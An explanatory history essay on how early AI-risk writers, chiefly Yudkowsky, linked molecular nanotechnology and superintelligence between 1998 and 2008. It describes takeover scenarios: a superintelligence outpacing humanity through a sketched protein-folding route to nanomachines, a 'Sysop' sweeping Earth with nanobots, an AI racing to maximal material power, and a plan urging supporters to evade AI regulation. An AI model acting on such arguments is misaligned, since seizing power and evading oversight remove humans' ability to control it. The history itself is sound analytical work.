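# AI as guardian against nanotechnology and as its wielder in early AI risk writing, 1998–2008

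## What was molecular nanotechnology, and why did the first AI risk writers care about it?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed method of manufacturing in which machines the size of molecules would put other molecules exactly where a design specifies. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in 1986 and for specialists in 1992. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. But in the late 1990s, a small group of people who debated the far future by email expected the technology within decades, and some expected it to kill everyone.

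Members of that circle were also among the first to write at length about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. They thought such a mind would have enormous power over matter, and around 2000 some of them cited that power as a reason to build one quickly, before nanotechnology arrived and destroyed humanity. By 2008 that expected power had become a main reason to fear a badly designed AI, because the AI could itself use nanotechnology to destroy humanity.

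### Drexler's proposal

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) starts by arguing that ordinary manufacturing is crude. Chipping flint, casting steel and etching silicon all move atoms in bulk, and even a 1980s transistor contained trillions of them. Cells work much more precisely. The ribosome, a molecular machine inside every living cell, follows instructions on a strand of RNA to join amino acids one at a time into a protein. Drexler took this as proof of principle that molecular machines can follow a program and build other molecular machines.

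Drexler expected engineers to start with protein, because cells already make it to order. They would design new proteins that work as motors, bearings and arms, then use those to build tougher machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond, since protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or overheat. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and a known obstacle was that biochemists in 1986 could not predict how a long natural chain would fold. Drexler thought engineers could avoid this problem by choosing chains that fold predictably, which natural proteins have not been under evolutionary pressure to do.

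The most important of the tougher machines is the assembler, which builds a structure by holding a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece until the two bond, then fetching the next molecule. Drexler pictured a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a tape reader behind it to supply instructions, and conveyors to bring in the molecules. Chemists, by contrast, mix molecules in a liquid and let them react wherever they collide. If a lumpy molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can seldom replace a particular one and leave the rest alone. Because an assembler could choose where each reaction happens, Drexler argued, it could put atoms into almost any reasonable arrangement.

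In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) gave the method its technical name, mechanosynthesis, which means using mechanical devices to guide molecular reactions. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT and is very different from *Engines*. Much of it is physics, with chapters on how far heat makes small parts wobble, how often a molecule lands in the wrong place, and how much energy moving parts waste. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the subject as a possible global catastrophic risk, reports that Drexler proposed devices that would position molecules to about a tenth of a nanometre and each perform more than a million operations a second. A system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). The foundation found no scientific consensus on whether any of this is feasible.

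The proposed machinery also changed. *Engines* described swarms of free-floating assemblers cooperating in a vat. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote the technology and prepare people for it, later analysis showed that this design was far from the most efficient. The favoured design became a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that turned pure chemicals into finished products. The AI writers of 1999 and 2000 mostly kept the older, more alarming vocabulary of *Engines*.

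### Self-replication and the doubling calculation

An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler. Drexler estimated how long that would take. One assembler arm needs about a million atoms. He estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processing equipment and a simple mechanical computer, would need under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He also assumed that it could place a million atoms per second, because a fast enzyme processes molecules at nearly that rate. At that speed, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, so the machine would copy itself in about seventeen minutes.

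If only the original made copies, ten hours would yield thirty-six of them. But each copy goes to work too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) machines. Suppose also that all the atoms are carbon, which gives each machine a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. Then:

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
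| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kg, more than the Earth |

These figures agree with Drexler's estimate that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

The calculation depends less on copying speed than on the assumption of unlimited supplies. *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds, and even at 10,000 seconds per doubling, replicators would reach the last row of the table in sixteen days. But at every doubling, every machine has to find the right molecules, get energy, shed its waste heat and function properly. Drexler's replicators float in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before they outweighed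 anything. He also warned that assemblers fast enough to lay down a metre-thick slab in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks, and might overheat and destroy themselves. The calculation shows how quickly replicators could use up their raw materials, but not which materials they could use. The frightening case is a machine that can live on soil, air and plants.

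The benefits would come from the same doubling. A ton of replicators could be reprogrammed to make a ton of something else, and Drexler described a rocket engine growing in a vat in less than a day with almost no human attention. A 1999 review of *Nanosystems* on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, described doubling as the step that would turn one machine into a useful workforce in a day or two. Drexler wrote that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it". He expected all this within ten to fifty years of 1986.

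### Grey goo and nanowar

Grey goo is a scenario in which self-copying machines get loose, outcompete living things and consume the living world to make more of themselves. People usually imagine it as an accident. The Foresight Institute says the idea became a major obstacle to many scientists taking Drexler's proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident and would require deliberate design. That seems right for most industrial designs, because a machine that needs purified feedstock or instructions from outside could not keep copying itself in the wild.

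Nanowar is the deliberate military use of the technology, and it can happen without any accidental escape. If a factory could make both weapons and more factories from common materials, a country with a very small industrial base, or perhaps a terrorist group, could arm itself quickly and cheaply. Open Philanthropy's examples are fairly mundane: new kinds of drones and easily produced centrifuges for enriching uranium. It also worries that a state might attack a rival to stop it from developing the technology first. Safety engineering does little against this danger, because the people building the weapons want them to be dangerous.

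Specialists were drawing this distinction by the spring of 2000. At the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* in Palo Alto, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle was to lead a session on "technical fixes". One was the broadcast architecture, in which replicators lack a full set of instructions and rely on signals from a central computer, so cutting the signal stops the copying. The session description states that such methods can effectively eliminate the accidental scenarios, but weapons pose greater uncertainties and will need active countermeasures. Another session, on controlling nanoweapons, involved a hypothetical war in which nothing seems to happen for a week and then everyone on the losing side disappears.

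Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central writer in this history, had changed his mind in the same way during 1999. In January, he predicted in *Major Technologies* that researchers would naively release their results and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. On 27 November, in an email thread titled *Custom molecules (gulp!)*, he dismissed grey goo as something any half-sane designer could avoid. He had been reading about the two world wars, and now worried that states would develop nanotechnology weapons and use them in a real war. Better engineering could not be expected to remove this danger, because it came from governments rather than careless engineers.

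### The people, and how AI came into it

Nanotechnology and AI were linked from the beginning. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines*, and the book has a chapter on thinking machines. In chapter 11, Drexler named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. These writers got their picture of the nanotechnological threat from *Engines*, so they encountered it alongside a warning about AI.

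Each technology also seemed likely to lead to the other. Drexler calculated that a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide and a billion bytes of storage would fit in a box a micron across, about the size of a bacterium. Computers like that would make processing power cheap, and many people at the time saw processing power as one of the main things AI lacked. An AI that could do engineering would, in turn, speed up the design of molecular machines. Anyone who believed in one technology therefore had reason to expect the other fairly soon after, so it was natural to argue about which would arrive first.

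Much of the arguing happened on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum that had run since 1991. The Extropians were technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. They regularly discussed the Singularity, a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised. In these writings it means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that without such intelligence the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build its own superior and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good added the proviso that the machine be docile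 enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting comments from 34 people and receiving them from 13. It ended with two weeks of open debate on the Extropian list.

Yudkowsky was one of the thirteen. Born in 1979, he had been writing about the Singularity online since he was seventeen. By 1998 he was sketching designs for a "seed AI", an AI that understands its own source code and repeatedly rewrites it until it exceeds human intelligence. In his early plans, nanotechnology was a source of hardware as well as a threat. He wrote in *Major Technologies* that as soon as nanotechnology could produce a computer able to run a seed AI, someone must attempt a Singularity immediately, before anything could go wrong.

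Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who also posted to the list, later became the best-known academic writer on superintelligence, and in 2008 he co-edited the book in which Yudkowsky's later view appeared. Both men had ties to the Foresight Institute. The programme for its May 2000 meeting, whose theme was "Confronting Singularity", lists Bostrom as a leader of a session on when machines would match the human brain. The session notes give the brain's processing power as between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second and assume that nanotechnology would far exceed that. They also include the question of whether an AI that improved itself would run away to superintelligence or meet diminishing returns. A separate session, led by the AI developer Peter Voss, was about "run-away AI". Its starting assumption was that an AI able to redesign itself could also reprogram its own goals, and that people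 would struggle to contain or outsmart it. The session on nanoweapons was offered the same weekend.

Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for the meeting, and the first post on the Foresight Institute's new blog was about it. At the meeting he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, the three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, with the stated mission "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital letter, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably benefit humans. An AI without such goals is "unFriendly".

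The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now calls for a halt to AI development. By its own account, its founders' goal in 2000 was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had already proposed such an institution in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published on 1 January 2000. A large part of his case for hurrying was that he wanted smarter-than-human AI to be developed before nanotechnology.

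## Why did Yudkowsky want AI built before nanotechnology?

In December 1998 Billy Brown (1998), a frequent poster on the Extropian list, asked Yudkowsky why anyone should build a seed AI. Brown thought doing so was extremely dangerous because people could not impose lasting constraints on a machine complex enough to rewrite itself. He suggested instead building a tool that would work on one assigned goal, stop when it had finished, and be unable to change its own code while running. People could have this tool sooner and use it to design better AIs and enhance human intelligence.

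An answer that appears to be Yudkowsky's survives because Brown quoted it in his reply. The reason was "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." If nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, Yudkowsky wrote, grey goo would do so a few years later. He would not even try to slow the research, because that would put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company trying to build an assembler. He added that he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

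### Why not ban nanotechnology, or defend against it?

Yudkowsky had an answer to each obvious alternative. In September 1999, he argued that suppressing research on a dangerous technology only does more damage, because the work moves to worse places or continues in secret, where outsiders can't correct its errors. But he favoured stopping a technology from spreading once somebody had it. If Zyvex developed nanotechnology first, he wanted the company to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get it, and he thought the United States should have done the same with nuclear weapons. His opponent in the thread, who posted as den Otter, replied that the United States had used up its supply of bombs on Japan and would have faced a large, experienced Soviet army. Den Otter thought delaying nanotechnology for as long as possible was the best way to keep it from spreading.

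Drexler had proposed "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would find and destroy hostile ones. In January 1999 Yudkowsky called them a pipe dream. He wrote that they might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but that military assemblers would defeat them every time. He did not expect deterrence to work either, because nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a surprise first strike and more rewarding to use. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to acquire them might attack while it still could.

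He credited much of this to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives. It describes roughly equal rivals who feel pressure to start rearming first, while new weapons make their nuclear arsenals vulnerable. But in that scenario, advanced AI has already fully automated military production. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that a nanotechnology arms race would be unstable than that it would happen before advanced AI.

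Brown wrote in April 1999 that if defences can contain a dangerous technology, people should hurry to build them. If nothing can contain it, he wrote, they have to find another technology that makes the problem irrelevant, such as space colonies or fast superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed that nothing could contain nanotechnology.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the list, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. The plan defined the goal as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", where a transhuman is any mind beyond the human level. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, because no Singularity could follow it. He considered AI the best candidate for achieving the goal and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure, so AI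 had to come first.

Yudkowsky expected the arrival of nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. Powerful organisations would develop the military uses as fast as they could and try to keep everyone else out. They would then use their weapons for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside these organisations tried to hack the systems or seize power. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, and saw a significant chance of extinction. He admitted that he could supply little detail, and that he could find no account of what stages the technology would go through, what each stage would make possible, or how long the software would take to write.

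To see which technologies could arrive in time, he gave each a CRNS date, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is when the technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list came first and sped it up. The date for uploading, or transferring a human mind to a computer, therefore assumes no help from molecular nanotechnology.

| Technology | CRNS date |
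|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that extend a brain with a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started his nanotechnology estimate with Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* magazine in 1995. He combined it with other expert guesses and adjusted for recent progress, arriving at a 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. His AI date had a simpler basis. In September 1999, he told a questioner that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box" without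 him in charge.

By these dates, AI would arrive ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought money and talent could speed it up a great deal, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010, ten to fifteen years sooner. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up. In January 2000, he gave a more basic reason to den Otter, who hoped to upload himself. Uploading would need advanced nanotechnology that would come after the first nanoweapons, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was developing.

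The later end of the target range was not very safe. If nanotechnology had a 50% chance of arriving by 2010, an AI finished in 2010 had only an even chance of being first. Finishing in 2005 would have been much better. On the older set of estimates, and assuming early and late surprises were equally likely, nanotechnology had roughly a one in six chance of arriving before 2007. Nobody built an assembler at any point in the range from 2002 to 2020. Yudkowsky had allowed for slower progress in both fields, but he thought nobody could count on having until 2020.

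To get AI built quickly, Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to develop the basic AI software in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system, and companies to build an industry on it that would pay for further progress. For the same reason, he wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He proposed that they keep copies of their work in several countries, be ready to move the project to Australia or China, and design it so that contributors could keep working anonymously if governments banned it.

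### The decision rule

An appendix to the plan explains how to choose between actions that make different futures more or less likely. For each action, multiply the probability of every future by its value, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions:

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
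| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not assign values to these futures. Let the Singularity be worth *S*, let nanowar be worth −*N*, and count everything else as zero. Then:

- Action 1 is worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*N*.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*N*.

Action 2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten, so it is better by 0.10*N* − 0.05*S*. This is positive whenever nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. If *N* and *S* are equal, action 1 scores 0.20*S* and action 2 scores 0.25*S*.

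Counting everything else as zero doesn't quite match Yudkowsky's view, because he thought life as people knew it could end only in self-destruction or in the invention of better minds. A future with neither only postponed the outcome. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a Singularity is worth 1, and a postponed world has a probability *q* of eventually reaching a Singularity. Action 1 is then worth 0.50 + 0.20*q* and action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*q*, so action 2 is better only if *q* is above one third. In an Extropian post in early 1999, Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of making it at no more than 30%. With *q* at 0.30, action 1 is worth 0.560 and action 2 is worth 0.555, nearly a tie.

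Yudkowsky would probably not have drawn any conclusion from such a small difference. He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic, and that it was the wrong method for the decision when small changes in the assumptions could change the answer. He used the rule of thumb that an action matters in proportion to how far it shifts the probabilities and how much better one future is than another. For example, someone who preferred a Singularity that began with uploaded humans might be tempted to sabotage AI research. Yudkowsky argued that such fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely, so even that person should leave the AI researchers alone.

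The table in the example has one entry for "Singularity", whether it goes well or badly. This matters more than the exact percentages, because an AI that killed everyone would count as a success.

### What if nanotechnology came first?

The plan's longest section covers what to do if the AI is late. The first priority would be to keep some people alive, probably in a space station. Yudkowsky wanted stations that could support life indefinitely, hold a population able to grow into a reasonably large culture, exist before military nanotechnology did, and stay out of the line of fire. He put saving the species ahead of saving the six billion people then living, because as long as some intelligent life survived, someone would eventually write an AI.

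This was a change from March 1999, when Yudkowsky had called den Otter's suggestion of escaping to Mars impractical and put its probability at effectively zero. At most, he had allowed for a space colony that used nanotechnology to support itself. His later plan did not really remove that difficulty. He proposed designing the stations in advance to shorten the wait between the invention of nanotechnology and the launch. If the builders needed nanotechnology to finish the stations, they would have to do so between the first assemblers and the first weapons, and he expected weapons to come very early.

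He had more hope for a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance but wait to run it until nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers. It would then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second (the usual figure is 200 million positions) to Kasparov's two, and joked that it was therefore about a billionth as smart. He thought that if the seed AI understood which parts of itself needed improving, it might work its way up to human intelligence.

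Yudkowsky called preparing this AI the single most effective strategy for dealing with the possibility of nanotechnology. He expected the first products of nanotechnology to include fast computers, which would be sold openly or, if Zyvex made them, be available to sympathetic colleagues. The dangerous period would then last only from the first nanotechnology to the first such computers, or slightly longer. But this AI would have been unusually risky to switch on, because nobody would have run it before, it would have started with enormous computing power, and its designers would have relied on search to find improvements they could not devise. Yudkowsky discussed whether it could become intelligent enough, but his description included no safeguards on what it would try to do.

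If that failed, he suggested attaching tiny devices to the neurons of a living person, in the hope of producing someone able to write the AI or otherwise save the situation. He acknowledged that machines able to operate safely inside a human body would be much harder to make than weapons that worked in the open air. He also planned for the aftermath of a nuclear war, which he thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might provoke. Survivors might be back in the same position in ten to fifty years, so he suggested that supporters store their knowledge of AI somewhere likely to escape the bombs, perhaps in Australia, to give AI a better chance in the second race.

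### Did he worry about what the AI would want?

Yudkowsky thought there was a high chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In March 1999 he wrote that how "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences, would treat humanity was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought a happy outcome from Powers was ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes combined. The following January, den Otter said that without evidence, people had to assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. In the plan he had published eight days earlier, he wrote that he did not think humanity could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

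On 14 March 2000, Yudkowsky told the list that a single superintelligence keeping order among all the others had at least a 30% chance of working, while uploading without one gave any particular person at most a 0.1% chance of survival. He wrote that nobody needed to know anything more than which number was larger. Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky admitted that the 30% was "pulled out of thin air", while the 0.1% followed from an assumption that only one member of a group of a thousand could win.

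The conclusion could hold with very different numbers, as long as humanity would almost certainly die without AI. If humanity had a 5% chance of surviving without AI, even a 10% chance with it would be an improvement. But that comparison leaves out the option of building the AI later and more carefully. Suppose an AI built now has a 50% chance of being good for humanity, and waiting carries a 30% risk of nanowar. Waiting is then worthwhile if the extra work raises the AI's chance above about 71%, because a 70% chance of avoiding nanowar multiplied by a 71% chance of a good AI is about 50%. If the risk of nanowar were 10%, the threshold would be about 56%.

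Bostrom had raised this possibility on the list in December 1998. He doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted its designers to give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival, and he thought they should take as many precautions as they had time for, which would depend partly on the state of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1998) disagreed with all of this and replied that delay might make things slightly or much worse, but never better.

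Yudkowsky expected precautions like Bostrom's to do harm. A programmer who told an AI to value human survival would have to define "human", and a bad definition might lead the AI to keep people alive for billions of years, forbidden to change and in endless torment. He also feared that small errors in built-in values would grow as the AI improved itself. He wanted it to look for correct answers about morality instead, hoping its reasoning would cancel out its makers' mistakes. When Bostrom said people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans, Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be immoral.

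Yudkowsky's theory about the AI's goals did not put human survival first. When another poster suggested in January 1999 that a sane AI would be at odds with an insane human culture, he answered that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs. This helps explain how he could expect a superintelligence to act rightly and still give humanity only even odds of surviving, since the right action might not include keeping humans. By December 2004, he was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

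Yudkowsky was in the same hurry when the Singularity Institute began. According to Timelines, he marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, because the institute now existed and he had a new AI design. A small private team would build the seed AI, and the open-source industry might be unnecessary. Two days later Natasha Vita-More, another member of the list, asked whether the institute would study the coming Singularity and how to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or was exercising a belief system. Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence," and added that time was valuable.

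The institute's early web page *An Introduction to the Singularity* was more reassuring about the result than Yudkowsky had been in January. In the October 2000 version, the institute answered yes, for its own design, to the question of whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity, and added that "if we didn't believe that, the Singularity Institute would not exist". It predicted that the AI would probably pass the human level around 2008 or 2010. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced that the institute had taken the page down as outdated. By then he had written *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long account of how to design an AI with good goals.

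### Would nanotechnology have been too hard for humans to design?

Brown had not accepted in 1998 that there was a race to win. He thought humans would find it hugely difficult to design even the simplest nanotechnological devices, because a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and more ambitious products would have more distinct parts than all of existing civilisation. Until somebody found a way round this, progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the others. That would make a sudden outbreak of grey goo, or a surprise conquest by whoever built the first assembler, very unlikely.

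Brown's comparison with the shuttle is probably exaggerated. A shuttle had about 2.5 million parts, and if Drexler's replicator of under 150 million atoms had as many, each would contain fewer than sixty atoms on average. Many of the parts could also be copies of one another, which would save design work. But the general point, that designing the machines might take far longer than copying them, does not depend on the comparison. Yudkowsky conceded some of it in September 1999, when he said that Zyvex should conquer the world but added that he did not think the company had the resources for the "matter programming" this would take.

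If Brown was right, nanotechnology in human hands was less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared, and there was less reason to hurry. A superintelligence would be more dangerous, though, because Brown's reassurance depended on every competitor facing the same obstacle. A machine that could do in a week the design work that would take thousands of engineers decades would no longer face it, and could get far ahead while everyone else was still taking small steps. This assumes that the main obstacle is design, rather than experiments or building the first tools, and that one system gets the ability well before others do. Den Otter saw the implication in his reply about Zyvex, where he wrote that the company would have little chance unless it used its nanotechnology to build an AI, in which case the AI would be the one to conquer the world.

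Brown had considered a single AI getting ahead, and it did not frighten him. In March 1999 he wrote that if self-improvement was easy, a seed AI would go from nanotechnology to something more exotic before people noticed, and he could not see it caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. If self-improvement was hard, he thought many enhanced minds would develop together and no single one would dominate. He had told Yudkowsky earlier that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power and would rather have a large community of near equals who could restrain one another, so his confidence about the first case rested on a guess about what the AI would want.

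Yudkowsky's plan needed an AI that could get ahead in this way, because a guardian no stronger than the governments it had to restrain could not stop them from fighting. He also expected the AI to use nanotechnology. In November 1999 another poster, Spike Jones, asked him whether the idea was for the AI to come first, develop nanotechnology itself and so give humanity a fighting chance, and Yudkowsky agreed. In the plan, he advised supporters to be careful when introducing the Singularity to newcomers. They could be vague about what superintelligences would do but should not promise a few helpful scientists of slightly enhanced intelligence, because a reader might later find out that he planned "to take apart the world on the molecular level".

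## What did Creating Friendly AI expect a superintelligence to do with nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky had once told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans, but by the autumn of 2000 he was trying to work out how to do so. He paused work on his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write what he expected to be a short companion paper on Friendliness. When he announced a draft the following April, it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design document. He released the finished book, *Creating Friendly AI*, on 15 June 2001, with a line of praise from Drexler at the front.

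In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to explain how to build an AI that would stay Friendly while it rewrote itself, even if its programmers had described the aim badly. Nanotechnology comes up in relatively few of the book's 278 pages. Most of those pages describe either a good AI using nanotechnology to rescue humanity or people about to develop it without an AI to protect them. A few lines, mainly in the glossary, concern a bad AI that takes people apart for their atoms.

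### Why assume that the AI has nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky thought a designer of Friendly AI should assume that the AI will go from ordinary ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that nobody will get a second chance after a serious mistake, and that the AI will have powerful nanotechnology of its own. These assumptions are cautious for a designer, whereas a cautious forecaster would assume that AI will improve slowly. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge, where a cautious builder would budget for half as many users as expected but design the bridge for ten times the expected number, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks.

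Nanotechnology matters because it removes a common reason for not worrying about an AI's goals. An AI that depends on the human economy has to cooperate with people to survive, whatever it wants. One that can make everything it needs would treat people well only if it wanted to. Yudkowsky added that designers should consider how much is at stake in a scenario as well as how likely it is. By strict arithmetic, which he did not think should settle the matter, a 0.1% chance of a self-sufficient AI would count as much as the certainty of an AI that ran a city's traffic, since the first would affect billions of people and the second a few million.

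He also thought the cautious assumption was the most likely one. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as the physical work allows. This would give it, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought nobody could avoid this, because it followed from how fast an AI could improve itself. People could influence only whether the AI would want to use the power, and for what.

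### From protein folding to nanotechnology

The January 2000 plan had human researchers developing nanotechnology by about 2010. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem could have it much sooner, in the time it took one laboratory to make a custom strand of DNA and another to turn that DNA into protein. Laboratories already sold both services.

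He gave this one sentence. Filled in with Drexler's 1986 proposal, the route has four steps:

1. The AI works out which chain of amino acids will fold into the molecular machine it wants.
2. It translates the chain into a DNA sequence, which is easy because biologists have known the genetic code since the 1960s.
3. One laboratory makes the DNA and another uses it to make the protein.
4. The proteins fold up and serve as the first tools, which build the tougher machines that Drexler described.

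Only the physical steps in Yudkowsky's route are slow. Brown had argued in 1998 that molecular machines would be extremely hard to design, but Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence could design them almost at once. This would give the AI a very large head start, since it would not have to wait for human nanotechnology to mature and would not need its own factory to begin.

The sentence does not mention that finding a chain that folds into a working machine is a different and harder problem than predicting how a given chain folds, or that the first proteins might fail. If each trip through the two laboratories took two weeks, an AI that needed fifty rounds of testing would take nearly two years to get its proteins. Yudkowsky wrote as if one round, or very few, would be enough. He returned to this route at greater length in his 2008 chapter.

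Creating Friendly AI did not assume that a superintelligence would need nanotechnology. It argued that a mind well beyond the human level would be enormously powerful with or without advanced machinery, and that people could not know what it might do because they were not that intelligent themselves. The paper treated nanotechnology as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, because humans could already imagine the technology.

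Nanotechnology would also make the AI more intelligent. In the glossary, Yudkowsky cited a design from Drexler's *Nanosystems* for a one-kilogram mechanical computer that would perform 10²¹ operations a second. He put the human brain at about 10¹⁷, so the computer would match ten thousand brains. He wrote in a footnote that an AI of roughly human ability with a computer like this would be a superintelligence. In another glossary entry, he described a Friendly AI using nanotechnology to harmlessly scan every neuron in a programmer's head and settle what the programmer had really wanted. He thought this should not be necessary, and that nobody should leave such questions open until the AI was that powerful.

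### The Transition Guide

Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI a "Transition Guide" if it has grown far more capable than humans and uses its abilities to get humanity safely through the Singularity. It would develop nanotechnology, then any more advanced technologies that physics allows, and find out what kind of existence lay beyond. He hoped the institute's own project would lead to this.

Some people told Yudkowsky that no really Friendly AI would take so much power, even temporarily. He replied that they were confusing physical power with dictatorship, since an AI might be able to rearrange every atom on Earth and still never order anyone about. He argued that people are right to distrust anybody who gathers power, but only because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and an AI would not have this tendency unless somebody put it there. He therefore saw no good reason why the Transition Guide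 "should not race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and to as much material power as it could get. He admitted that this depended on whether only humans are corrupted by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to make the decision itself.

This answers only one reason for worry. An AI with no desire for power could still do terrible things with that power if its goals were slightly wrong, and the faster it acted, the less time anyone would have to notice.

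### The Sysop

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. In the "Sysop Scenario", the Transition Guide builds or becomes a superintelligence called the Sysop, which Yudkowsky described in the glossary as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The Sysop manages all the matter in the solar system as an operating system manages a computer's memory. A program can change its own memory freely but cannot overwrite another program's. Similarly, people could do almost anything with their own share of matter but could not kill, injure or alter anyone else without permission. Someone who tried to build a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an error message.

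He guessed that events would go roughly like this:

1. The Transition Guide creates nanotechnology by the quickest available route.
2. It becomes a Sysop or builds one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or with even smaller machines if physics allows them.
4. Everyone may stay on Earth, perhaps only while thinking it over, or become an upload and receive one six-billionth of the solar system.

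The third step would physically resemble the spread of grey goo, with machines reaching every part of the planet. Because it comes before the fourth, the machines would arrive before anyone had chosen anything. People would be safe only if the AI wanted to offer them a choice.

Yudkowsky's case for a single Sysop instead of many independent AIs was partly a response to *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as uploads in separate communities, or "polises", each with its own operating system. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, he argued, most might be good and a few might shut themselves off from everyone else, but eventually somebody would create an aggressor. It would consume everyone in the solar system who was not already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

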